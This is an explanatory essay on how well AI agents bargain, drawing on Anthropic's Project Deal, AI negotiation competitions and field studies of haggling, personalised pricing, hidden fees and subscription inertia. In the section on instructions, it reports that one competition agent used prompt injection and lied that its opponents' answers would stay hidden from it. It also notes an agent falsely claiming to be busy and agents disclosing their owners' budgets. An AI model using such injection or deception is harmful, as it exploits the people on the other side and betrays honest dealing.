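In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 69 of its employees in San Francisco trade their belongings through AI agents. Each employee had $100 to spend, and Claude first interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then haggled on the office's messaging system without consulting the employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods.

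Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one counted. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Without random assignment, people with better things to sell might have ended up with the better model. Since the same people offered the same things each time, Anthropic could compare prices for a single item. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

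Across the 782 deals in all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents.

People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in the ultimatum game protect themselves by refusing unfair offers, but that protection doesn't work if a bad price looks ordinary.

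We can't calculate what share of the surplus moved from these dollar amounts alone, because it also depends on the range of prices both sides would have accepted. For an item that sells for about $20, $2.68 is 27% of the surplus if that range is $15 to $25, but only 9% if it is $5 to $35.

The sample was also unusual because the participants were volunteers from the company that sells both models, trading with colleagues for small sums. The lottery assigned the models but not the trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its advantage came from searching rather than haggling.

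Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated much larger purchases, including cars and property. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The table compares DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators among their models, with three weaker ones (GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models from Alibaba) in 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal:

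| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from list price | Average payment compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| Weaker model | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% to 5.1% | About 1% to 2% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Weaker model | 11.3% to 17.4% | About 7% to 14% lower |

A weak seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than its price does. If a product costs the seller 70 and the price drops 14%, from 94 to 81, the profit drops 54%, from 24 to 11.

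A weak buyer lost much less, probably because she knew the list price. Two equally strong agents settled only 6% below it, so a buyer who got no discount at all would have lost little. The list price limited her loss, just as the rival who sells the machine at 85 does. It would protect her less if the AI seller could set the list price and had no competitors to limit how high it went.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measures shares of the surplus directly, using a game in which the possible gains are known. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop resells it for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and they get nothing if they fail.

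In most of the 9,840 negotiations, both agents used the same model. But Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini from the same company:

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | $655 | $777 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | $562 | $931 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | $824 | $680 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | $607 | $926 |

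When GPT-5.2 bargained with GPT-5-mini, it took about 59% of the surplus, averaged over both roles. Replacing one GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 made the surplus 4% to 5% larger, but the remaining GPT-5-mini earned 12% to 14% less than it had against another GPT-5-mini. It was still far better off than with no deal.

Capability had a clearer effect on the total surplus when models bargained with copies of themselves. The weakest group of models achieved 91.0% of the possible surplus, the middle group 96.4% and the strongest 98.9%. These figures don't include the surplus lost to delay. The agents needed nearly three rounds on average, while perfectly rational players would need 1.25. With the discount factors Liang and Xu gave them, the agents kept only about two thirds of the possible surplus.

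### Deals worse than no deal

Some agents signed contracts that left their owners worse off than no deal would have, even though Liang and Xu had told every agent to refuse a loss. In the weakest group, 19.2% of agreements lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none in the strongest. One shop's agent offered $2,400 for 40 units, expecting a small profit. At $60 each, the shop couldn't have made a profit even by selling all of them, and on average it would have lost $239. A seller's agent accepted $900 for 45 units that cost $1,350 to make.

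Almost all of these contracts involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, older models that don't work through a problem before answering. In these negotiations each model faced a copy of itself, so the losses came from its own arithmetic errors rather than a cleverer opponent's traps. A more capable opponent could look for contracts the other agent is likely to miscalculate.

In the consumer simulations, the smallest Qwen model exceeded its owner's budget in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. When the budget was generous, many agents stopped bargaining once the price was within it, so their owners got smaller discounts than owners with smaller budgets. Some owners paid more than the list price after the seller's agent asked for the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller's agent raised the price towards it.

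Liang and Xu recommend software that checks each contract for a loss before an agent can sign it. This would have caught both mistakes above. It would help less with contracts such as gym memberships, whose value depends on how often the member goes.

### What the owner's instructions change

Some Anthropic employees told their agents to bargain hard. These employees' items sold for about $6 more, but nearly all the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions.

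Instructions mattered more in a competition that MIT researchers describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations over things like a used chair, a rental contract and a job. The researchers used another AI model to score how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was.

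Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, but in deals over several issues they earned slightly less than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms in the deals they made, but more of their negotiations failed. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much.

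An AI can be friendly and still take a large share. One competition entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and listen, then use everything it had learned "to get every drop of value". It did well on both deals and profits. But people wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other ways, so the competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the warm agents' better results.

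Inject+Voss, one of the most successful agents at claiming value, used prompt injection, which means sending text that another AI mistakes for an instruction from its own operator. It asked its opponents to list their offers from first to final and told them that the answers "will not be visible to me". It could see the answers and used them to demand better terms. This isn't fair dealing, because the agent lied about who would see the answers and disguised its own message as a system instruction. Its opponents rated it in the bottom 12% of all agents.

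An honest seller may not need this trick. In the consumer simulations, many buyers' agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary. An agent that reveals its owner's budget gives away her information rent, and a ban on lying doesn't prevent that.

Careful preparation also worked, without any such trick. The agent that earned the most in negotiations over several issues was instructed to work out its priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims before speaking, and to keep this analysis to itself. Vaccaro and colleagues report that its opponents gave it the second-highest rating of all the agents. Formally fair exchange allows all of this, and a more capable AI could presumably do it better.

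### Patience that agents only partly use

An owner can also tell an agent how patient to be. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor and told each side both factors. They compared the agents' deals with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side also learns what it can from the offers it sees.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share between AI agents |
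|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |

Liang and Xu analysed four factors that might affect the split: patience, the level of demand, who made the first offer and how capable the models were. Together these explained only about 15% of the variation, and patience accounted for 90% of that, or roughly 14% of the total. The analysis didn't include which company had made the model. It also couldn't show much about an advantage in capability, because both sides used the same model.

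The agents clearly responded to patience, but much less than the theory predicts. Lowering the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved her share, but it made almost no difference. *LLM Rationalis?*, published in December 2025, reports a similarly weak response to bargaining power. It compared four language models with human negotiators, in some cases giving one side more power. People adapted to how much power they had, while the models aimed for fixed points near the ends of the possible range regardless.

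Weak buyers currently do better because AI sellers misjudge their own bargaining power. In the last row of the table, the patient seller could have limited the buyer to 13% of the surplus but left her 40%. For the machine with a surplus of 40, those shares correspond to prices of about 95 and 84. A seller that understood its position better could charge the higher price without breaking any rule, so today's splits may understate what a far more capable AI would take.

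The owner may also want an agent to act more patient than the owner is. When Liang and Xu assumed that a seller's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the seller more by bargaining as though the factor were 0.9. But this required telling the buyers' agents that it was 0.9 as well, which would be a lie. Liang and Xu didn't test whether a seller could gain by keeping its patience secret instead.

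### When the models come from different companies

*Project Deal* suggests that the more capable agent gets better terms. Liang and Xu argue that this doesn't hold across companies, and that a model's maker predicts the split of the gains better than its capability rank. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that more capable models don't negotiate better.

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These figures show whether a model does better as a buyer or as a seller, but not how it would do against a different one. For that, Liang and Xu paired the three companies' best models and had them swap roles. The first three rows below average their results over both roles, and the last gives the earlier pair for comparison:

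| Pair | Share of the first | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 59% | 41% |

The choice between two companies' best models can therefore matter as much as the choice between a company's best model and a smaller one. But Liang and Xu never paired one company's strong model with another's weak one, so they didn't test whether a large gap in capability would outweigh differences between companies. Qwen3-Max may also have been less capable at this task than other companies' best models. It wasted 6% to 8% of the surplus as the seller, and it was the seller in the only three loss-making contracts among these 1,440 negotiations.

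Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested models from different companies with large gaps in ability. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models as both buyer and seller. This fits *Project Deal* and suggests that differences between companies matter most when the models are close in ability.

The results also make more sense if the split depends on how hard a model tries to win as well as how well it can bargain. Gemini-3-Pro typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, and when selling, Qwen3-Max tended to offer prices only a little above its costs. These habits could explain why, in *PieArena*, GPT-5.2 took a smaller share of price-only deals than the older GPT-5. They may also explain why the statistical programs that Qian and colleagues tested, which pushed hard for trades in their own favour, gained more from trading than general language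 models did.

If this is right, comparing two models from the same company is a better test of capability, because their training probably has more in common. The test is still imperfect, because models from one company can bargain very differently. When each of Alibaba's three models played itself, the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91%. Liang and Xu also say that their experiment can't identify which part of a company's training produces the differences.

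A better experiment would pair strong and weak models from every company in both roles, and train versions of each model to bargain more or less hard. If the stronger model still took more when both sides bargained equally hard, *Project Deal*'s result would apply more widely. If its advantage disappeared, training would matter more than capability. The experiment should also enforce a ban on lying, since even in Anthropic's friendly market one agent falsely claimed to have been busy moving into a new home.

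The owner of a far more capable AI seller would partly choose how hard it bargains. An owner who wanted the largest possible profit would have a strong reason to train away any preference for fair splits like GPT-5.2's.

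## Field evidence on haggling and personalised prices

An owner who trains away an AI's preference for fair splits gains only what harder bargaining can bring in. Markets where people haggle with their own money give some idea of that amount, because buyers there often pay different prices for the same thing.

### What a good bargainer is worth

Hospitals usually negotiate their own prices with the few companies that make coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold open blocked arteries. Grennan (2011), in *Price Discrimination and Bargaining*, compared what hospitals paid for the same stent in September 2005. The middle half of the prices spanned $310 per stent, or about $300,000 a year per hospital.

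Some hospitals may pay more for a stent because they need it more, and others because they bargain less well. To separate the two, Grennan (2014), in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, studied 96 American hospitals. He used doctors' choices to estimate how much more each stent was worth to a hospital than its next best option, estimated the maker's cost, and then examined how the hospital and the maker split the difference. Bargaining ability accounted for 79% of the variation in prices between hospitals.

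On his scale the strongest hospital scores 100, the weakest 40 and the average stent only 30. The maker's share of the gains is roughly its own score divided by the two scores together:

| Hospital | Score | Maker's share | Same share applied to the AI's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100 | 23% | Price of 69 |
| Average | 65 | 32% | Price of 73 |
| Weakest | 40 | 43% | Price of 77 |

The gap between the best and worst human bargainers in this market is therefore about 20% of the surplus. Even the weakest hospital kept more than half of it, though the sellers were large multinational companies.

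"Ability" here means whatever Grennan's estimates of value and cost leave unexplained. It could include a manager's power to overrule doctors who insist on one brand, which is closer to having a good outside option than to being persuasive. Between 2004 and 2007, hospitals near the bottom in bargaining ability improved by about 11% a year relative to the makers, and those near the top by 4%, which Grennan sees as a sign of learning. People could also learn from dealing with an AI, but the AI would be learning from all of them at once.

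*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analyses more than 25 million haggles on eBay, where the sums are smaller and many of the bargainers are amateurs. It counts buyers as patient if they later chose the slowest delivery. Patient buyers of used goods paid less by about 7% of the product's usual price, as Rubinstein's model would suggest. Buyers with ten times as much haggling experience paid about 4% less, and sellers with ten times as much got about 3% more. For new goods, which have a better-known market price, neither patience nor experience clearly helped buyers.

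These are correlations, and patient buyers may just pick shabbier goods. Patience and experience together explain only about 0.1% of the variation in used-goods prices. The buyer's identity predicted the price much better than they did, and better than the product did. Buyers evidently differ in some other way, which could be skill, taste or need.

Backus and colleagues also found that an offer halfway between the two sides' latest positions was 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than its size alone would predict, and could do better than a slightly more generous one. An AI could exploit this by starting with a higher list price, which raises the midpoint. If a buyer opens at 60 whatever the AI asks, halfway is 80 when the AI lists its machine at 100, and 95 when it lists it at 130. A high list price isn't a false statement, so the AI may use one.

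NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* reports that sellers who list at a round hundred receive first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than those who list at nearby non-round prices. An AI with data on millions of sales could find many such easily missed patterns.

### Worthwhile deals that fail

Human haggling also wastes some of the possible gains from trade. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations between American businesses over used cars. The seller first holds an auction with a secret minimum price. If the bidding falls short, the seller bargains with the highest bidder. About 35% of these negotiations failed, and in more than half of the failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Those missed deals lost 12% to 23% of the possible gains from trade.

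Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's reservation price and gains from trade are uncertain, no voluntary bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. But Larsen estimates that the best possible procedure would lose only $9 to $59 per car. Real bargaining over cars sold by dealers lost $377 to $1,123 more than that.

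One cause may be that in this market an employee of a third company relays the parties' offers by phone. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) found that the best of these employees were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. The best ones helped the two sides agree sooner and didn't push those who disagreed to keep bargaining.

Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied haggling over 36 products on eBay, nearly all of them used. For the median product, at least 37% of worthwhile deals failed, compared with roughly 21% to 27% for used cars, as calculated from Larsen's results. A buyer may lose little when a haggle on eBay fails, though, because someone else is often selling the same product.

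Experience didn't reduce these failures. The estimated minimum was higher for experienced buyers and for sellers with more reviews, perhaps because people who hold out for better prices lose more deals. It was lower when sellers let eBay's software automatically accept or decline offers at thresholds they had set.

A capable AI that avoided this waste could take more than half of the gains and leave people no worse off than when they bargain with each other, as in the students' job-offer exercise. If two people would lose a fifth of the gains and split the rest evenly, each would get 40%, so the AI could match that and keep up to 60%.

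How much a far more capable AI could claim would depend on its bargaining position as well as its skill. *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* (Larsen and Zhang, 2021) compared what each side got in the used-car market with what it would have got from a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Dealers and sellers were about equally strong on average, but car manufacturers were much stronger as sellers, as were sellers with many competing bidders.

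### Software that bargains with suppliers

Some large companies already use software to bargain, mainly over contracts too small for human buyers to spend time on. Walmart is the best-known case. Many of its smaller suppliers had signed standard terms because nobody at Walmart had time to negotiate with them. In a pilot with 89 suppliers, Walmart used software from Pactum that proposes trades to suppliers by text chat. For example, a supplier might give a discount or accept later payment in return for a longer notice period before Walmart can end the contract.

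*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, saving Walmart 1.5% on average and giving it longer to pay. For a wider rollout, Walmart reported agreement with 68% of suppliers and savings of 3%.

These are a customer's own figures, and Walmart employees co-wrote the article. The savings are measured against the old terms, not against what a human buyer would have achieved. Many of these suppliers had faced no real negotiation before, so much of the saving may have come simply from asking.

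We also can't tell from a 3% saving how the split of the surplus changed. A supplier with a profit margin of 10% gives up 30% of its profit when it cuts its price by 3%, but one with a margin of 40% gives up only 7.5%. Walmart told Bloomberg in 2023 that three out of four suppliers preferred bargaining with the software. Their preference is weak evidence about the terms they got, because Anthropic's employees rated their deals as equally fair whether the stronger or the weaker model had made them.

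In *AI and Procurement* (2022), Ruomeng Cui, Meng Li and Shichen Zhang tested a simpler automated buyer. They asked suppliers on an online wholesale platform for price quotes, sometimes as a human buyer and sometimes as a chatbot. Suppliers quoted the chatbot higher prices, unless it mentioned that the buyer used a smart system to choose among suppliers. They treated a buyer who had only automated the request as an easy customer, but quoted less when faced with the threat of a well-informed choice. A weak bargainer who had such a system could truthfully make the same threat.

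### Prices calculated from a registration form

A seller that can predict what each customer would pay doesn't have to haggle. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested how well personalised pricing works at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to advertise jobs.

In the first experiment, in 2015, nearly 8,000 new business customers each saw one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399, chosen at random. Differences in how many signed up therefore showed the effect of price. Demand was surprisingly insensitive to price. Quadrupling the usual price of $99 cut sign-ups by only a little more than half.

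Dubé and Misra then looked for the kinds of employer that cared most about price. Before seeing a price, each employer had filled in a form with details such as its location and the job it was advertising. The researchers turned the answers into 133 yes-or-no features and used the lasso, a statistical method that discards features that add little to a prediction. They repeated the estimate many times with different weights on the customers to see how uncertain it was. For each combination of answers, their program then chose the price with the highest expected profit, allowing for that uncertainty.

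A second experiment tried the prices on new customers. Some saw $99, some saw a single higher price of $249, and the rest saw a price calculated from their own answers. The researchers estimate these profits, with the profit at $99 set to 100:

| Pricing | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | 100 |
| Most profitable single price | 155 |
| Personalised prices | 186 |

Most of the profit gain came from learning that ZipRecruiter had been charging everyone too little. Personalising prices raised profit by about a further 19%. An AI seller's first advantage over a human one might therefore simply be that it tests prices properly.

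Compared with the most profitable single price, personalised prices reduced customers' total surplus by roughly a quarter. More than 60% of customers benefited because the program charged them less than that single price, but the others lost more than these customers gained. The baseline matters a great deal, since most of the customers who benefited by this measure would still have paid more than the original $99.

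Customers here kept about three quarters of the surplus that the best single price would have given them, whereas perfect price discrimination would have left them with none. In the earlier example with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a seller would take about the same share of buyers' surplus by sorting them into four or five equal bands, which is much less precise than knowing each buyer's value. Two employers who gave the same answers saw the same price, even if one was desperate to hire and the other was only curious.

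As the theory would suggest, customers' total surplus in Dubé and Misra's simulations didn't fall steadily as the data became more detailed.

The experiment covers one product, bought by businesses, over a few weeks. Customers who knew that their answers affected the price might have changed them. A seller that could also read an employer's messages, see how urgently it was hiring and ask follow-up questions would have much better information, but the experiment can't show how much more of the surplus that seller would capture.

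### What Uber took and what it left

Uber apparently didn't keep most of the gains from trade in 2015, even though it set the fares and had records of millions of people's trips. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen and colleagues, 2016) used the way Uber rounded its prices to measure how much riders gained. Uber's surge pricing multiplied the normal fare when cars were scarce. Its software calculated an exact multiplier but showed riders a rounded one, so 1.24 became 1.2 and 1.26 became 1.3. Conditions were nearly identical on either side of a rounding boundary such as 1.25, so any jump in refusals there came from the price.

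Cohen and colleagues used almost 50 million observations to estimate that riders in four American cities gained about $1.60 for every dollar they spent on UberX, Uber's basic service. If Uber kept 25 cents of each dollar and passed the rest to drivers, it took less than a seventh of the combined gains to itself and its riders, even before subtracting its other costs.

That is a small share for a seller with so much data, but Uber wasn't using the data to charge each rider the most they would pay. Riders at the same place and time generally saw the same multiplier. Uber also had competitors and wanted to grow, which gave it reasons to keep fares low. The estimate also has weaknesses: it relies on Uber's data, Uber employees helped write the paper, and few riders saw the very high prices needed to measure the largest gains.

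Surge pricing itself seems to have helped riders. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (2025), Juan Camilo Castillo modelled Uber's market in Houston and compared surge pricing with fares that don't respond to changing conditions. Riders gained the equivalent of about 3.6% of total spending on rides, while drivers lost about 1% and Uber about 0.5%. A fare that changes with the supply of cars can be lower at quiet times and still keep cars available at busy ones. Such fares respond to scarcity rather than to each person's willingness to pay, although both kinds of price change from one minute to the next.

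Uber later separated what a rider pays from what a driver earns. Under upfront pricing, its software quotes the rider a fare and offers the driver a payment, and the gap between them can vary from trip to trip. The driver has a few seconds to accept the offer and doesn't know the rider's fare.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that Uber's cut has grown under this system. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford collected records of 1.5 million trips from 258 British drivers for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. After Uber introduced variable pay and fares in 2023, its median cut rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it was more than half the fare. Average pay, before drivers' costs, fell from about £22 an hour to £19. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated from American trip records that Uber's cut rose from 32% to 42% by the end of 2024.

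Uber disputes such findings. The British drivers volunteered their records, so they may not be typical, and neither study had a comparison group of drivers on the old system. A larger cut also isn't all profit, because it has to cover costs such as insurance. Still, the drivers' position resembles that of someone dealing with a capable AI. They receive a stream of separate final offers from software that has data on both sides of the trade, while they can see only their own side.

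### Tests on shoppers

In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published early findings on surveillance pricing, based on documents from six companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, that help other businesses set prices. The six had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. The staff found that the companies' tools could use a person's location, shopping history and mouse movements to tailor prices, discounts or the order in which products appear.

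The findings show what the tools can do, but the staff relied largely on hypothetical examples and didn't measure how often shops charged people different prices. In one example, software identifies a customer as a new parent and shows her more expensive baby thermometers first. The seller gains by choosing what she sees, without personalising any price, so a law that covers only prices might not stop it.

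In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, reported evidence of different prices for the same groceries on Instacart, a delivery service. They had asked 437 volunteers to look up the same items in the same shops. About three quarters of the items had more than one price. The highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest, and the total for the same basket differed by about 7%.

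Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random and hadn't used personal data. The volunteers' results didn't show otherwise. The Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the differences could cost a family $1,200 a year, but the family would have to keep getting high prices, and truly random differences would tend to even out over many purchases.

Random price tests can still lead to personalised prices, since Dubé and Misra also began with one. A company that knows how different kinds of shopper reacted to random prices has most of what it needs to set a different price for each kind. Instacart stopped its tests within two weeks of the report.

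### How an AI negotiator differs from a platform

A superhuman negotiator would share two of these platforms' main advantages. It would have data on each person, probably more detailed than a registration form gives, because it could learn from the conversation. It would also control the offer, including the opening price, the deadline and which alternatives the person sees. Nothing in the field evidence suggests that these advantages weaken as a system becomes more capable. ZipRecruiter's program used only a form and a fairly simple statistical model, and it still raised profit by nearly a fifth over the best single price.

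The low share that Uber took in 2015 is a weaker guide to what a far more capable AI could take. Uber sold a standard service at a fare that it applied to many riders at once, so it couldn't charge the keenest riders more without losing others. An AI that negotiates separately with each person would lose only the customers it misjudged, and it could often make them a second offer.

Public scrutiny would also be weaker. The volunteers caught Instacart because hundreds of people could look up the same box of cereal at the same time. An AI could offer every customer a slightly different machine, warranty and payment schedule, so no two prices would be directly comparable.

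Comparing prices does seem to help buyers when they can do it. In *Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (2020), Grennan and Ashley Swanson studied hospitals that gained access to data on what others paid for medical supplies. Prices fell mainly at hospitals that had been paying relatively high ones. Forcing a seller to charge everyone similar prices, by contrast, can backfire. The published version of *Price Discrimination and Bargaining* found that more uniform stent prices would hurt hospitals because the makers would compete less hard.

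An AI's customers could pool their contracts in the same way, and software could estimate what each warranty and payment schedule was worth. Each customer would then know roughly what similar customers had paid, unless the AI had made secrecy a term of the deal.

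## Field evidence on hidden fees and lock-in

Knowing what other customers paid doesn't help a buyer who misjudges what she herself will pay. She may use the product less than she expects, overlook a fee, or keep paying after she has lost interest. Economists have measured how much such mistakes cost buyers or earn sellers in markets where buyers could have read the terms.

### Members who rarely go to the gym

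*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) compared the contracts people chose at three New England health clubs with how often they went. At the two more expensive clubs, members could buy ten visits for $100, pay a flat fee of up to $85 a month on a contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled, or pay for a year on a contract that then expired.

The 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid roughly the full price averaged 4.4 visits a month in their first six months, at $17.27 a visit. Four out of five would have paid less with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member paid $1,423 and would have saved $614 by using passes.

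That loss is relative to a cheaper contract at the same club. Passes for her roughly 80 visits would have cost $809, so the membership left her worse off than having no gym only if she valued the average visit at less than about $18.

Members seem to have chosen badly because they expected to go more often than they did. The 48 gym users DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed in a shopping mall expected to go an average of 9.5 times in the next month, while the members in the club data averaged 4.2 visits. At 9.5 visits, the monthly contract would have been a good deal. Telling people about the option to pay per visit didn't solve the problem. One health insurer's material listed both a discounted monthly fee and a price of $6 per visit, and those who took the monthly fee still paid $10.31 per visit.

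Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, which cost her $187. Someone who has stopped going loses $2.33 a day. If waiting for a more convenient day saves her at most $10 of effort, DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated, a rational person would wait about four days.

If the $187 is typical of the members who lost $614, late cancellation caused a little under a third of their loss, and paying a flat fee for too few visits caused the rest. The renewal rule probably contributed to both, because members with the expiring annual contract lost nothing on average compared with buying passes. But members chose their own contracts, and annual members went slightly more often, so the rule may not explain the whole difference in losses.

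It also affected whether experience helped:

| Price per visit among those still enrolled | Monthly contract, renews automatically | Annual contract, expires |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | $17.27 | $15.22 (whole first year) |
| Months 7–12 | $22.56 | |
| Second year | About $21 | $11.32 |

Annual members who seldom went let their contracts lapse. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months.

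### A fee that appears at checkout

At the gyms, the contract's effect is hard to separate from the kind of person who chose it. The ticket marketplace StubHub avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in August 2015, which Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. Of several million users, half saw full prices from the start, and the other half saw prices without StubHub's fee of about 15% until the checkout page.

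Users who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more over the ten days. They were 14% more likely to buy something, and those who bought spent 5% more, partly because they chose better seats. Everyone saw the full price before paying, and many of those who saw the fee late dropped out at checkout. But fewer than a quarter went back to look at other tickets.

Since only the display differed between the groups, the whole 21% came from design. Experience reduced the effect only a little:

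| Earlier visits to StubHub | Share of users | Extra spending when the fee came late |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 67% | 22% |
| 1 to 9 | 27% | 22% |
| 10 or more | 6% | 15% |

After the experiment, StubHub showed everyone the fee late. Users who had already been shown the fee late for ten days then spent about as much as the others. If those ten days had taught them to expect the fee, they should have spent less.

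Buyers got more tickets and better seats for the extra spending, so it wasn't all a loss to them. StubHub's whole fee was 15% of the price. If a buyer picks a ticket listed at 100 because it is worth at least that to her, and then pays 115, she loses at most 15. A late fee like this therefore harms each buyer much less than the printer seller harmed people who overlooked the price of ink.

### What happens when a payment card expires

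A subscription can cost more than the customer expected simply because it continues. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to estimate how many people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want. When a bank replaces a card, the customer usually has to give the new details to each service she subscribes to, and if she does nothing, the subscription ends.

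One study followed subscribers to ten large American services through a payment card network. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points in a normal month, but by 8 points a month around the time a card was replaced. Grocery spending recovered fully after the replacement, so people hadn't simply stopped using the card.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how often subscribers think about cancelling. In their first model, people are inattentive, and the average service's subscribers make an active decision in 18% of months. Sellers' revenue was 87% higher on average than it would have been if subscribers had been attentive every month, with increases ranging from 14% to 230% across services. At the service with the largest increase, attentive subscribers would have stayed for 3.9 months instead of 14.2. At a service with the average increase, nearly half of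 revenue comes from months that attentive subscribers wouldn't have paid for.

Einav and colleagues' second model assumes that subscribers are attentive but find cancelling a nuisance, and it gives an average revenue increase of 120%. The card data can't show which model is right, although they suspect that inattention matters more. Under either model, the contract's design lets the seller earn revenue from subscribers' inertia. They estimate that making subscribers confirm every six months would remove almost half of the extra revenue, even if no one became more attentive.

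Subscribers don't seem to have learned much from experience. The drop was about as large when a subscriber's card was replaced 18 months after sign-up as when it was replaced after six.

These estimates treat the set of subscribers as fixed, but someone who knows she will forget to cancel may never subscribe. There is good evidence that many people know this about themselves. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, offered more than a million readers of a European newspaper a trial subscription that either renewed or ended automatically. Automatic renewal made money for the newspaper in the short term, but it cut the number of people who took the offer by 35%. Over 20 months, it reduced the number of subscribers by 23%.

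The two results are compatible because wary people stay away and the rest forget to cancel. As a rough illustration, a service that earned 87% more from each subscriber but lost 35% of its sign-ups would earn about 22% more in total. The two figures come from different markets, so this calculation only shows how much of the gain wariness could remove.

### Paying more for staying

Inertia can be expensive even when no seller sets out to profit from it. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that changed its health plans. Employees had to choose a plan in the year of the change, but afterwards they kept it unless they asked to switch. According to LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), employees lost more than $2,000 a year by not adjusting their plans.

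Three of the plans covered the same services and doctors, so they differed only financially. According to Econlib (2014), the price of the most generous of these plans rose, giving the 559 employees in it a clear financial reason to leave, but most stayed. The employer's default kept them in the plan, but nobody had designed it to exploit them, so their loss looks like the result of ordinary inertia.

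Handel also found that reducing inertia could backfire. If everyone chose well, healthier employees would leave the generous plan, and its price would rise for the sicker ones who remained. An AI assistant that switched each client to her best plan could have the same effect.

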